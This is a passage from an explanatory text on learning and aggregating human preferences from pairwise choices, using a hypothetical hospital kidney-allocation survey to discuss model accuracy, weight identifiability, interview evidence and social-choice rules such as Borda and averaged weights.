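To claim that it has learned something about this nurse in particular, the hospital also has to show that her model beats the pooled model on the same held-out answers. Only the answers where the two models' predictions differ can show which is better. If her model gets 25 right and the pooled model gets 23, their predictions may differ on only four answers, with her model right on three and the pooled model right on one, which could easily be chance.

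Adding information about individuals often improves a pooled model very little. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot replies. Information about the individual raised held-out accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. People did differ consistently in how much they weighted several features, especially a reply's length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate those weights well.

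Easy questions inflate all these accuracies. With five independent features, one patient is ahead on at least four of them in 37.5% of random pairs, and almost any sensible weights will predict most of those choices. Suppose 20 of the 30 questions are easy, and a model gets 98% of them right but only 60% of the other ten. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but it would still score 82% if it guessed at random on the hard questions. The hospital should therefore report accuracy on the hard pairs separately, and identify them without using the model it is testing, for example by how evenly the features divide between the two patients.

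Accuracy also leaves out how confident each prediction was, which log loss includes. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.69. Wojtowicz and colleagues used both measures to compare the usual linear model with a curved one that adds the square of every feature. They fitted each model separately to each person.

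| Data | Answers per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, curved | Log loss, linear | Log loss, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 0.285 | 0.263 |
| Food donation | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.447 | 0.542 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.005 | 2.024 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 0.512 | 0.544 |

On the Moral Machine data, the linear models were more accurate than random guessing, but their log loss was worse than that of always predicting 50%, because they were often confident and wrong. A hospital that used such a model's probabilities, for example to decide which cases to send to a committee, would do better without the model.

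The curved model did better on both measures only in the kidney data, where each person had answered about 480 questions. In the food donation data, it improved predictions for 3 of 19 people. Those participants gave only 45 answers each, so the error from estimating seven more weights was larger than any gain from the curves. The result is therefore no evidence that they weighed each factor linearly. In a small study, the simplest model will often predict best regardless of how people decide.

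### Different weights, same choices

Suppose patients who gain more years from a transplant also tend to be able to work longer hours. The table shows how often three invented people would pick Patient A. One cares only about years (a weight of 1 on years and 0 on hours), one only about hours (0 and 1), and one about both equally (0.5 each). Patient A's lead is measured in units of five years and ten hours.

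| A's lead in years | A's lead in hours | Years only | Hours only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| −2 | −3 | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| +1 | +2 | 73% | 88% | 82% |
| −3 | −3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| +2 | −2 | 88% | 12% | 50% |

On the first four pairs, all three people usually make the same choices, so a model with any of the three sets of weights would predict their choices well. A few answers on the last pair are enough to distinguish someone who ignores work hours from someone who ignores survival. Without that pair, a large pooled study could in principle tell them apart by small differences, such as 73% against 88%, but only if the logistic model were exactly right.

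If real patients show the same correlation, all three models will usually rank them the same way. The rankings start to differ when a patient would live long but can't work.

Even when the data determine the weights, the most important feature may not have the largest weight, because a weight's size depends on the unit used to measure its feature. In the kidney example at the start, the weights were 0.10 per year of life gained and 0.40 per dependant. If patients differ by up to 20 years and two dependants, life-years can change the total by up to 2.0 and dependants by up to 0.8. Among patients who would all gain about the same number of years, dependants would matter more. A claim about importance therefore has to specify the range of patients it covers.

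### Strength of preference and consistency

Comparing weights between people is harder still. Suppose a surgeon's fitted weights are 0.80 per dependant and 0.40 per year of waiting, and a nurse's are 0.40 and 0.20. It looks as if the surgeon cares twice as much about both. But the model estimates only a product:

fitted weight = precision × underlying weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues use "precision" to mean how reliably a person picks the option they find better. At zero precision the person chooses at random, and as precision grows the choices become certain. Doubling the surgeon's precision has the same effect on her choices as doubling all her underlying weights, so no number of pairwise comparisons can separate the two. Repeating questions doesn't help either, since a strong preference and high precision both produce the same answer every time.

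Ratios of weights avoid the problem because the precision cancels. The surgeon and the nurse both treat one dependant as worth two years of waiting, so nothing in their choices suggests that they disagree. But a ratio of two uncertain weights is even more uncertain, and it could be almost anything if the weight on waiting could plausibly be zero, which will often be the case with 30 answers per person.

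In the Bradley-Terry model, an option with a 90% chance of being chosen over another has nine times its score, but that ratio gives only the odds of being chosen, not how much more valuable the option is. If the person's precision fell by half, the fitted utility gap would shrink from 2.2 to 1.1 and the odds from nine to three, even though the person's values hadn't changed. Someone who always prefers ten extra years to nine has infinite odds of choosing ten, but hardly anyone would call ten years infinitely better. In a pooled model, 90% might also mean that nine people in ten slightly prefer one option. The scores in the kidney exchange study are odds of this kind, so they can't show how much more one patient deserves a kidney than another.

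### When nearly everyone agrees

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that a lopsided result can make predictions about other pairs very fragile, even though it looks like the safest thing a small study can find. In the paper's example, the data compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. People choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. One trained model puts the first figure at 99.99% and another at 98.01%, and both get the second right.

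The Bradley-Terry model predicts the missing pair, A against B, by multiplying the odds of A beating C by the odds of C beating B, which are 1 to 49 in both models. In the first model, A beats C by 9,999 to 1, so A should beat B by about 204 to 1, or 99.5% of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) In the second model, A beats C by only 49 to 1, so A should beat B 50% of the time. The models differ by about two percentage points on A against C and by nearly fifty on A against B.

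Small studies can't measure the odds that matter here. If all 20 staff pick A over C, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, which covers odds from about 5 to 1 up to infinity. Adding participants would narrow the interval slowly. It is much more efficient to ask staff to compare A and B directly, or to link the two through patients who are a closer match for both.

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained a language model on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. They fixed one preference at 99%, varied a second, and tested the pair that the training data left out. After fairly small changes in the data, the model went from almost never preferring one animal in that pair to almost always preferring it. Some of these swings fell outside the region where the formula predicts them, so the formula doesn't fully explain them. They conclude that designers must either accept this fragility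 or weaken the strongest preferences. A penalty on large weights weakens those preferences, but it also understates how firmly people agree.

### How people say they decide

Interviews can help show whether people decide by adding up weighted features. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public online about who should get a kidney. Participants first said which features of a patient ought to count, then talked through three pairwise comparisons. In the first, two features that the participant had just called relevant favoured different patients. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the earlier kidney research, where people had often changed their answers to them. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and looked for common themes.

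Half of the participants applied a threshold to a feature or transformed it in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it approached five years, when they thought dialysis became dangerous. A linear model can't represent this. If the first dependant is worth one point and the second nothing, a straight line will give each roughly half a point, so it understates the first and shows a preference about the second that the participant doesn't have.

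For some participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that child dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. A linear model, however, gives each feature the same weight in every pair.

On hard comparisons, eight participants decided by a single feature, often after dismissing others on which the patients were close. A linear model can imitate someone who always uses the same feature by giving it a huge weight, but it can't imitate someone who ignores small differences. One participant described a rule like choosing by life-years unless the patients are within four years of each other, and then by dependants. Suppose patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependants, Y would gain 17 and has one, and Z would gain 14 and has two. Someone following this rule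 picks Y over X and Z over Y, but X over Z. No scoring rule can reproduce these choices, because X would have to score both higher and lower than Z.

The interviews also give some support to the linear model. Four participants handled hard cases by awarding points. When the researchers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting the features and adding them up was closest to their own. However, they could say only which features weighed more, not how much more.

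A researcher can add a known threshold or interaction as another feature, but five features form ten possible pairs, and 30 answers are too few to fit a weight for each. Researchers also can't tell from a model's accuracy what it is missing. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that learns a separate rule for each feature, such as a threshold or a curve, and then adds the results. It predicted 90% of choices in both of the repeated kidney studies, against 90% and 89% for logistic regression. In the new model's fit for one participant, life-years mattered only when a patient had no dependants. The logistic model missed this pattern, but its accuracy for that participant was 76%, against 78% for the new model.

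Nobody knows how that participant really decided, so Cousins and colleagues also simulated people whose decision rules they wrote themselves. One simulated person gave a patient a point for gaining more years than the other patient, a point for having any dependants and a point for waiting more than six years, with some random variation. After 1,000 comparisons, logistic regression misdescribed this process but still predicted 74% of choices, while the model that recovered the thresholds predicted 76%. The hospital could not detect a difference that small with six held-out answers per person.

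Twenty interviews can show that a strategy exists, and one clear case can refute the claim that everybody adds up weighted features, but 20 interviews can't show how common a strategy is. Even if the 20 people had been a random sample, finding a strategy in 10 of them would be compatible with anywhere from 30% to 70% of the population using it. With only three comparisons per person, the researchers also couldn't test whether the strategies people described would predict their other choices.

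People may also be wrong about how they decide. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared participants' accounts of their choices with models fitted to those choices. Across five studies, people were often highly accurate, though some were much less accurate than others. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which is mainly about whether language models can describe their own decisions, puts the highest correlation yet observed between people's reported and actual weights at about 0.80. A correlation of that size would still leave about a third of the variation unexplained.

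The wording of the question seems to matter. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people who rated an attribute as important favoured chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on text measures meant to capture it. Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

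The hospital could therefore ask staff about particular choices soon after they make them, turn each explanation into a rule, and compare how well the rule and the fitted model predict answers that were not used to build either. If a nurse says she cares only whether a patient has dependants, a model with a yes-or-no feature for dependants should predict her remaining answers better than one that counts them.

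### From choices to values

A correct account of how the nurse decides would still not explain why. Most people in the kidney interviews thought waiting time should count, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long a patient had suffered on dialysis, and some thought it fair that those who had waited longest should go first. All of them could have the same fitted weight on waiting time, so the weight can't be used to predict how each would respond if a new form of dialysis made waiting harmless. The people concerned with urgency or suffering would presumably stop counting waiting time, while those concerned with fairness might not.

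Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference contains very little information because it only ranks one option above another. People construct preferences from reasons, and those reasons use richer concepts, such as health or helpfulness, that both describe a thing and judge it. A system that learns only the rankings has no good way to tell how a person would want them extended to new situations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

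Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function assumes every pair of options can be compared. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. Slightly improving one option can test whether a person finds two options equally good. If a person considers two patients exactly tied, one more year of life for Patient A should make them choose Patient A. A person who is still torn did not consider the patients tied.

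A forced choice hides both this and indifference. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) uses questions about who should receive a kidney to study indecision, while earlier work looked only at strict preferences. If staff could decline to choose, the hospital would still have to ask whether they were indifferent, found the patients incomparable or wanted more information.

The best way to defend choice data is to claim less for it. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) answers critics who say that inferring preferences from choices relies on hidden assumptions about people's minds, particularly their beliefs. She thinks the criticism shows only that defenders of the approach must accept a limited appeal to mental states. The hospital therefore has to know what staff understood by "20 years of life gained", but not why they cared. It can define a preference as a pattern of choice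 and study that pattern directly.

The reply also has a practical side. Somebody will get the kidney, so whoever decides has to trade years of life against years of waiting, even if the two are incomparable in principle. A fitted rule makes that trade explicit, so staff can inspect it and object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and their objection to learning them is weaker for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Ranking patients on five known features is a very narrow task of this kind.

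This reply is a convincing defence of using the model, but it means giving up the claim about values. The hospital could say that its rule reproduces how staff choose between patients described by these five features, but not that it captures what they think a fair allocation is. It would also have little basis for extending the rule to a feature or treatment that nobody asked about. The researchers are also partly responsible for how narrow the task is. Most of the people interviewed thought that work hours shouldn't count at all, and some worried that using obesity would punish patients for their genes or their poverty. Someone who objects to using a feature may end up with the same near-zero weight as someone who has never thought about it.

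### What more participants would change

Recruiting more people helps with some of these problems and does nothing for others.

| Problem | Would more participants help? | Would more answers from each person help? | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average held-out accuracy is imprecise | Yes | Somewhat | Cross-validation |
| One person's held-out accuracy is imprecise | No | Yes | Cross-validation |
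| Two features are correlated | Slowly, for pooled weights | Slowly | Pairs in which the features pull apart |
| Weights mix strength with consistency | No | No | Ratios of weights |
| Near-unanimous pairs distort other predictions | Slowly | Slowly | Asking about the missing pair |
| The model misses a person's thresholds or interactions | Hardly | Yes, with hundreds of answers | Interviews, then a test on held-out answers |
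| Nobody knows how common a strategy is | Yes, if drawn at random | No | A short survey based on the interviews |
| Choices leave out reasons | No | No | Asking for reasons |
| Some options are incomparable | No | No | Letting people decline, and asking why |

The answers in the second column assume that new participants face the same kind of questions as the original ones did. Interviewing all twenty staff for 45 minutes each would take 15 hours of their time, as much as giving a ten-minute questionnaire to another 90 people. The questionnaires would improve the estimate of the average weight on waiting time, while the interviews could show that staff who give waiting time the same weight do so for incompatible reasons.

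## Combining individual answers into a collective preference

Even if the hospital knew every staff member's weights exactly, it couldn't say what "the staff" prefer until it chose an aggregation rule. It could count how many people favour one patient over another, average the strength of their preferences, or compare how high each patient stands in their rankings. These are different quantities, and recruiting more people only makes the estimate of the chosen one more precise. In an example from *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 each. The first option has the higher total, but the second is better for whoever is worst off.

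### Three rules and three winners

Suppose 12 of the 20 staff care only about years of life gained, with a weight of 0.25 per year. The other eight care only about dependants, with a weight of 2 for each. Three patients need a kidney.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants | Utility to the 12 | Utility to the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Y | 18 | 1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Z | 10 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 |

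Under the Borda rule, each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Averaging the individual weights gives 0.15 per year and 0.8 per dependant. For the pooled model, suppose everyone compares all three pairs many times, with the usual logistic variation in their answers. The 12 only slightly prefer X to Y, so they pick X 62% of the time, while the eight pick Y 88% of the time. Together, the two groups pick Y in 58% of comparisons between X and Y.

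| Patient | Borda points | Score from the average weights | Share of pooled comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 3.0 | 49% |
| Y | 20 | 3.5 | 56% |
| Z | 16 | 3.9 | 45% |

The Borda rule chooses X, the average weights choose Z, and the pooled model chooses Y, which is everyone's second choice.

The last column determines the pooled model's ranking because of a theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) about Bradley-Terry models that give each option its own score. Fitting the model makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number. If every pair comes up equally often, a higher score means more predicted wins, so the option with more recorded wins must have the higher score. With only three patients, a pooled model with weights on the two features gives the same ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning*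 (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reaches the same result for any "hidden context" that affects answers without appearing in the data, such as who gave them.

The pooled ranking, which both papers describe as a Borda count, differs from the Borda result in the second column of the table because the theorem counts answers, while that column uses each person's settled ranking. If nobody ever wavered, both would choose X. But people waver when they find two patients about equally good, so a pooled model gives some weight to strength of preference, up to a limit. The eight already pick Z over X 99.8% of the time, so caring twice as much about dependants would hardly change their answers, although the increase would count in full in the average of the weights.

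Averaging therefore gives more influence to people with large weights, and a large weight can simply mean that someone answers consistently. If the eight had the same values but answered less consistently, so that their fitted weight was 1 instead of 2, the average would favour Y over Z.

The Borda rule has a different weakness: its result depends on who else is on the list. Suppose a fourth patient would gain 17 years and has one dependant, and the eight break ties by years gained. Everyone ranks the newcomer just below Y. With three points for a first choice, Y gets 40 points and X gets 36, so Y overtakes X although nobody has changed their mind about either. Halpern and colleagues warn that pooled models of chatbot replies may have the same weakness, since a language model often produces many near-copies of one answer. A patient's score from averaged weights doesn't depend on the other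 patients.

A single set of pooled scores may also fail to describe the group. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that a population's choices need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The choices in this example don't follow it. Y beats X 58% of the time and X beats Z 56% of the time, so under the formula Y should beat Z 63% of the time, but the staff pick Y over Z only 54% of the time.

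Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours options that many people find acceptable over those with deeper but narrower support. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Some chatbot developers reduce the answers on each pair of options to a majority verdict before fitting a model. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

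### Which errors cancel

Researchers often defend noisy individual models by saying that the errors cancel in the group, which is true of independent errors in a weight. With 30 answers each, the standard error falls from about 0.45 for one person's weight to 0.10 for the average over the same twenty people. Rankings can benefit in the same way. *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014) simulated courses in which each student ranks a small bundle of classmates' work. Whenever the grading was noisy, the Borda rule recovered the true order better than the two alternatives, and its reliability fell only slightly as the noise increased.

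An error that everyone shares doesn't cancel. Suppose the wording of the questions raises every person's weight on dependants by 0.3. The expected squared error of the average over n people is then

0.3² + 0.2/n

which is 0.100 for twenty people and 0.090 for two thousand. A hundred times as many participants would remove almost all the random error and leave the 0.3 untouched.

In the kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues, half of the participants saw the two patients in reverse order on the screen, so averaging should roughly cancel any habit of picking the upper one. But in an earlier survey used to choose the features, the instructions gave age as an example of something a policy might consider, and 80 of the 100 people then named age. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the example probably influenced the answers. They hoped the effect was small, because age had also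 been a common answer in informal versions of the survey. Averaging the 100 answers can't show whether they were right, because everyone had read the same instructions.

The error from leaving out a group, or from including too few of its members as the Moral Machine did with women, doesn't cancel either. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a system follows the average weights of N participants, the expected loss of welfare compared with following the population's average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their proof requires the participants to be drawn at random from that population.

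Random switching between answers shrinks a majority even when both sides switch equally often, as described in the section on repeated answers. If the majority is less sure and switches more often, it can lose. In the example above, 12 of the 20 staff prefer X to Y, but Y wins 58% of the recorded comparisons. Someone who treats wavering as error would say that the pooled answers misidentify what most staff prefer, though someone who thinks strong preferences should count for more might welcome the result.

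### When the sample has the wrong majority

Even with perfectly accurate answers, a small random sample can favour the wrong option. If 60% of a large population prefers A and the hospital draws 20 people at random, the number who prefer A follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k people preferring A is

C(20, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 20. Adding up the cases from zero to nine gives a 13% chance that most of the sample prefers B. The chance of a ten-ten tie is 12%. About one such study in four would therefore fail to find the majority that exists.

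| People drawn at random | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 70% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% wrong, 16% tied | 13% wrong, 12% tied | 2% wrong, 3% tied |
| 50 | 20% wrong, 9% tied | 6% wrong, 4% tied | 0.1% wrong, 0.1% tied |
| 100 | 13% wrong, 5% tied | 2% wrong, 1% tied | practically never |

These figures hold only if everyone gives their usual answer. If each person answers once and departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, the 60% majority appears as 57%, and the chance of a wrong majority among 20 people rises from 13% to nearly 20%.

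A sample of twenty is therefore fairly good at detecting a lopsided majority but poor at detecting a narrow one. If the twenty are the whole committee, this isn't a problem, because a 12 to 8 vote shows the committee's actual majority. A ranking is riskier than a single vote because it depends on many comparisons, some of which will usually be close.

### Scores for eight kidney patients

The kidney exchange study shows what a pooled ranking can reasonably do. In the first survey, each of the 100 participants named four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the team discarded attributes that the American matching system already used, such as medical compatibility. The team then turned the three most popular categories into attributes with two values each: age (30 or 70),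 drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission).

In the main survey, 289 participants each judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 answers. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers, with a separate score for each type. They later tested a second set of weights that kept the same order but had tiny, equal gaps.

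| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Fitted score | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
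| 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

Every pair came up 289 times, so the scores follow the same order as the shares in the fourth column, as the theorem requires.

The matching program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of transplants that the available donors allow. Among the solutions with that number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. For example, suppose two patients have blood type B, each with a donor of type A, but only one pair with the opposite combination is available to swap. The patient with the higher score gets the transplant, and the other has to wait.

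Freedman and colleagues tested this in 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Without the scores, about 62% of patients of every type found a match. Adding the scores left the overall rate about the same, but patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as patients of the bottom type. The change mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

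Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights made very little difference, and so did using other sets of weights in the same order. This makes sense for a tie-breaker. If two solutions differ in only one patient, the one with the higher-scoring patient is chosen, whether the scores are 1 and 0.236 or 1 and 0.999. The gaps between scores matter only when solutions differ in several patients. For example, one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type have a total fitted score of 1.003, against 0.472 for two patients of the second type. With evenly spaced weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the two patients of the second type are chosen instead. The simulations suggest that such cases had little effect overall.

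The result would be very different if the program could trade patients of one type for a larger number of another. Under the fitted scores, one patient of the top type outweighs four of the second type, whose scores total only 0.945, or about 360 of the bottom type. Under the evenly spaced weights, any two patients outweigh any one. The two sets of weights are almost interchangeable for breaking ties, but they differ greatly as measures of what a life is worth. Survey participants never compared one patient with several, so Freedman and colleagues considered it inappropriate to use the scores that way. The simulations support using the ranking of patient types to break ties, but they can't validate the gaps between scores because those gaps barely affect tie-breaking.

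They also assume that the order is correct. With 289 participants from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, sampling error in the order is modest, though Freedman and colleagues note that these people may not represent the public and that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. With 20 participants, the order would be much less certain. The fitted scores imply that about 60% of these people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, and that about the same share would choose the younger patient if both had skin cancer. Two pairs of neighbours in this ranking therefore match the close case in the previous table.

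### A lottery instead of a single score

A fixed order always puts the same patients first, even though some participants disagreed with it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same answers to estimate how weights vary between people. Its model assumes that the weights on age, drinking and cancer follow a bell curve in the population, and it estimates their averages, spread and correlations. Whenever a patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the program draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. These weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own views.

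To evaluate the method, Freedman measured each recipient's place in the ranking drawn for that donor, from 1 for the most preferred type to 8 for the least. Over 50 simulations, the median of the average rank was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with equal weights. All three versions matched about the same number of patients.

This test favours the new method because it evaluates each match using the same randomly drawn weights that the method used to make it, which a program with fixed scores does not use. The result shows that the method works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the participants would prefer it. They might object that two identical patients can receive different priority because of a random draw. But the draw also gives unusual views some influence, which they would not have under a fixed order.

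### How much influence a minority gets

Averaging weights looks like a natural compromise, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it can give a minority much less than its share. They studied the averaging method that Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed for self-driving cars. Their model has two groups, with complete agreement inside each, and it scales everyone's list of weights to the same length so that nobody gains influence by having larger weights. (This removes the advantage that the eight staff had in the hospital example.)

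With weights of equal length, only their direction matters. By the angle formula from the previous section, two people whose weights are at an angle φ disagree about a fraction φ/180° of pairs. The average lies somewhere between the two groups. If it is at an angle δ from the majority, the minority gets its way in a fraction δ/φ of the disputed pairs. For a minority with a share α of the population,

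tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% | 11% |

The minority does worst when the two groups want exactly opposite things. Averaging then shrinks all the majority's weights by the same proportion, so the minority loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues also considered groups that misreport their preferences to get a better result. A stable outcome doesn't always exist in that case, but whenever it does, the majority wins every dispute.

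In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) modelled preferences country by country from Moral Machine data and compared several rules for combining them. A single model of the pooled data performed much like simple vote counting, which suggests that pooling also favours the largest groups.

Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would give a minority its exact share on average. But, as Feffer (2023) notes in a summary of the research, people may dislike being at the mercy of somebody they don't know. Baharav and colleagues found a fixed rule that also gives minorities their share. Their angular mean is the direction that makes the average squared angle to everyone's weights as small as possible. For two groups, this means minimising

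(1 − α)δ² + α(φ − δ)²

The solution is δ = αφ, so a 30% minority wins exactly 30% of the disputes at any angle below 180°. The general theorem covers any number of groups and features. If options vary equally in every direction, a like-minded group that makes up a share α of the population will agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it counts pairs on which everybody already agrees and applies only to people with identical weights. In real data, no two people have exactly the same fitted weights, so each of 404 participants counts as a separate group and is guaranteed agreement on only one pair in 404. A minority of 120 people with similar but not identical weights formally has no guarantee as a group.

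### Whether small samples can tell the rules apart

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on existing data, including responses from the 19 food donation participants and the 404 participants in the later kidney study. Besides the arithmetic and angular means and the Borda rule, they tested the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers, and Proportional Sequential Borda, which fills the ranking from the top and reduces a voter's influence over the remaining places each time that voter helps to choose a patient.

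The reported figures show how far each rule exceeds people's proportional entitlements. Multiplying each figure by one person's share of the population gives a simpler measure, the percentage of pairs on which the worst-served participant agrees with the collective ranking.

| Rule | Food, all features | Kidney, all features | Food, two features | Kidney, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 33% | 10% | under 0.1% |
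| Angular mean | 58% | 33% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Borda | 58% | 33% | 9% | 3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 58% | 33% | 30% | 19% |

With all the features included, the five rules are practically indistinguishable. The weights of any two food donation participants were 62° apart on average, and at such angles the means are nearly the same. The arithmetic and angular means differed by 1.1°, which would reverse the collective preference on about six pairs in a thousand. All five rules easily met the proportional standard, but one kidney participant disagreed with the collective ranking on two thirds of pairs.

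The uncertainty from who happened to take part is much larger than the difference between those two means. If the 19 people were a random sample, their average would typically be about 14° from the population's, according to a rough calculation from the angles between participants. That is enough to reverse about 8% of pairs. For the 404 kidney participants, the same calculation gives nearly 3°, still more than the 1.2° between the two means.

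The comparison between rules is more precise than this might suggest, because all five combined the same people's answers. The choice of rule hardly mattered for these 19 people, but it might matter for everyone connected with the charity. A random sample of 19 could easily miss a group that makes up 5% of the population. If that group wanted the opposite of everyone else, its preferences would have some influence on the angular mean and almost none on the arithmetic mean, but a sample that missed the group wouldn't reveal this difference.

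To see how the rules differ, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features on which people's directions varied most. For food donations, these were the time since an organisation's last donation and the total it had received. For kidneys, they were past alcohol problems and criminal record. With only these features, the arithmetic mean gave some kidney participants less than their tiny entitlement, while the angular mean met the entitlement for everyone.

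These are useful stress tests of the rules, but the food version is poor evidence that the participants really disagreed. Each participant answered only 45 questions. If nobody cared about either feature and the fitted weights were pure noise, their directions would scatter evenly around a circle, and the average angle between two people would be 90°, close to the actual average of 86°. Picking the most varied pair of features also tends to pick the noisiest pair.

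Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people in both the food data and the data from the earlier repeated kidney studies mostly agreed on the direction of each feature (whether it counted for or against an option) but differed in how much weight they gave it. Disagreement about direction was much more common in the Moral Machine and Community Alignment data. The researchers also calculated how much total welfare would be lost if a randomly chosen participant decided each case, compared with following the average weights. The loss was 16% for kidneys, 26% for Community Alignment, 31% for food and 42% for the Moral Machine. Because they treated large weights as strong preferences, some of the apparent loss may reflect differences in how consistently people answered.

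They also estimated how much each person's participation helps or harms every other participant, which matters for knowing who loses under a rule. To check these estimates, they split each person's answers into random halves and repeated the calculation on each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data, where people had answered about 400 questions each, but only 0.46 in the food data, where 45 answers per person were too few to estimate these effects reliably.

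The hospital's 30 answers per person would probably be too few as well. The hospital could still apply several rules for combining the same 20 fitted models, repeat this with resampled staff, and list the patients whose order depends on the rule. Where the order does depend on the rule, as it would for X, Y and Z, collecting more answers won't determine which patient should come first. Someone responsible for the transplant programme has to decide whether eight people with strong views should outweigh 12 with weaker ones.

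## Judging what a small study supports

Suppose the hospital drew its 20 participants at random from all 2,000 staff. After fitting and combining its models, it finds average weights of 1.5 for years of life gained, 0.5 for elderly dependants and 0.4 for years of waiting, on the scale used earlier, where people's weights have a standard deviation of 1. It drafts this conclusion: "Hospital staff care more about a patient's dependants than about time on the waiting list, and nurses feel this most strongly." The study doesn't support either half of that sentence, even if the arithmetic is correct.

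### How to read a finished study

A reader who has only the published paper can test a conclusion like this in six steps.

1. Write down the claim as one sentence. If the abstract and the results make different claims, use the stronger one, because people will repeat it.
2. Name the population that the claim covers, and compare it with the people who took part and how they came to do so.
3. Name the options that the claim covers. In the hospital's questions all the dependants were elderly, so the results don't cover patients with small children.
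4. Find the unit of analysis, which is whatever a repeat of the study would draw afresh. For a claim about staff it is a person, so the sample size is 20, not 600.
5. Look for repeated questions and for intervals. The hospital asked nothing twice, so nobody knows its participants' response stability.
6. Ask whether another plausible sample would reverse the conclusion.

A rough formula helps with the last step. Divide the estimate by its standard error and call the result z. If nothing else is known about the effect, the chance that a second study of the same size will point the other way is

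Φ(−z / √2)

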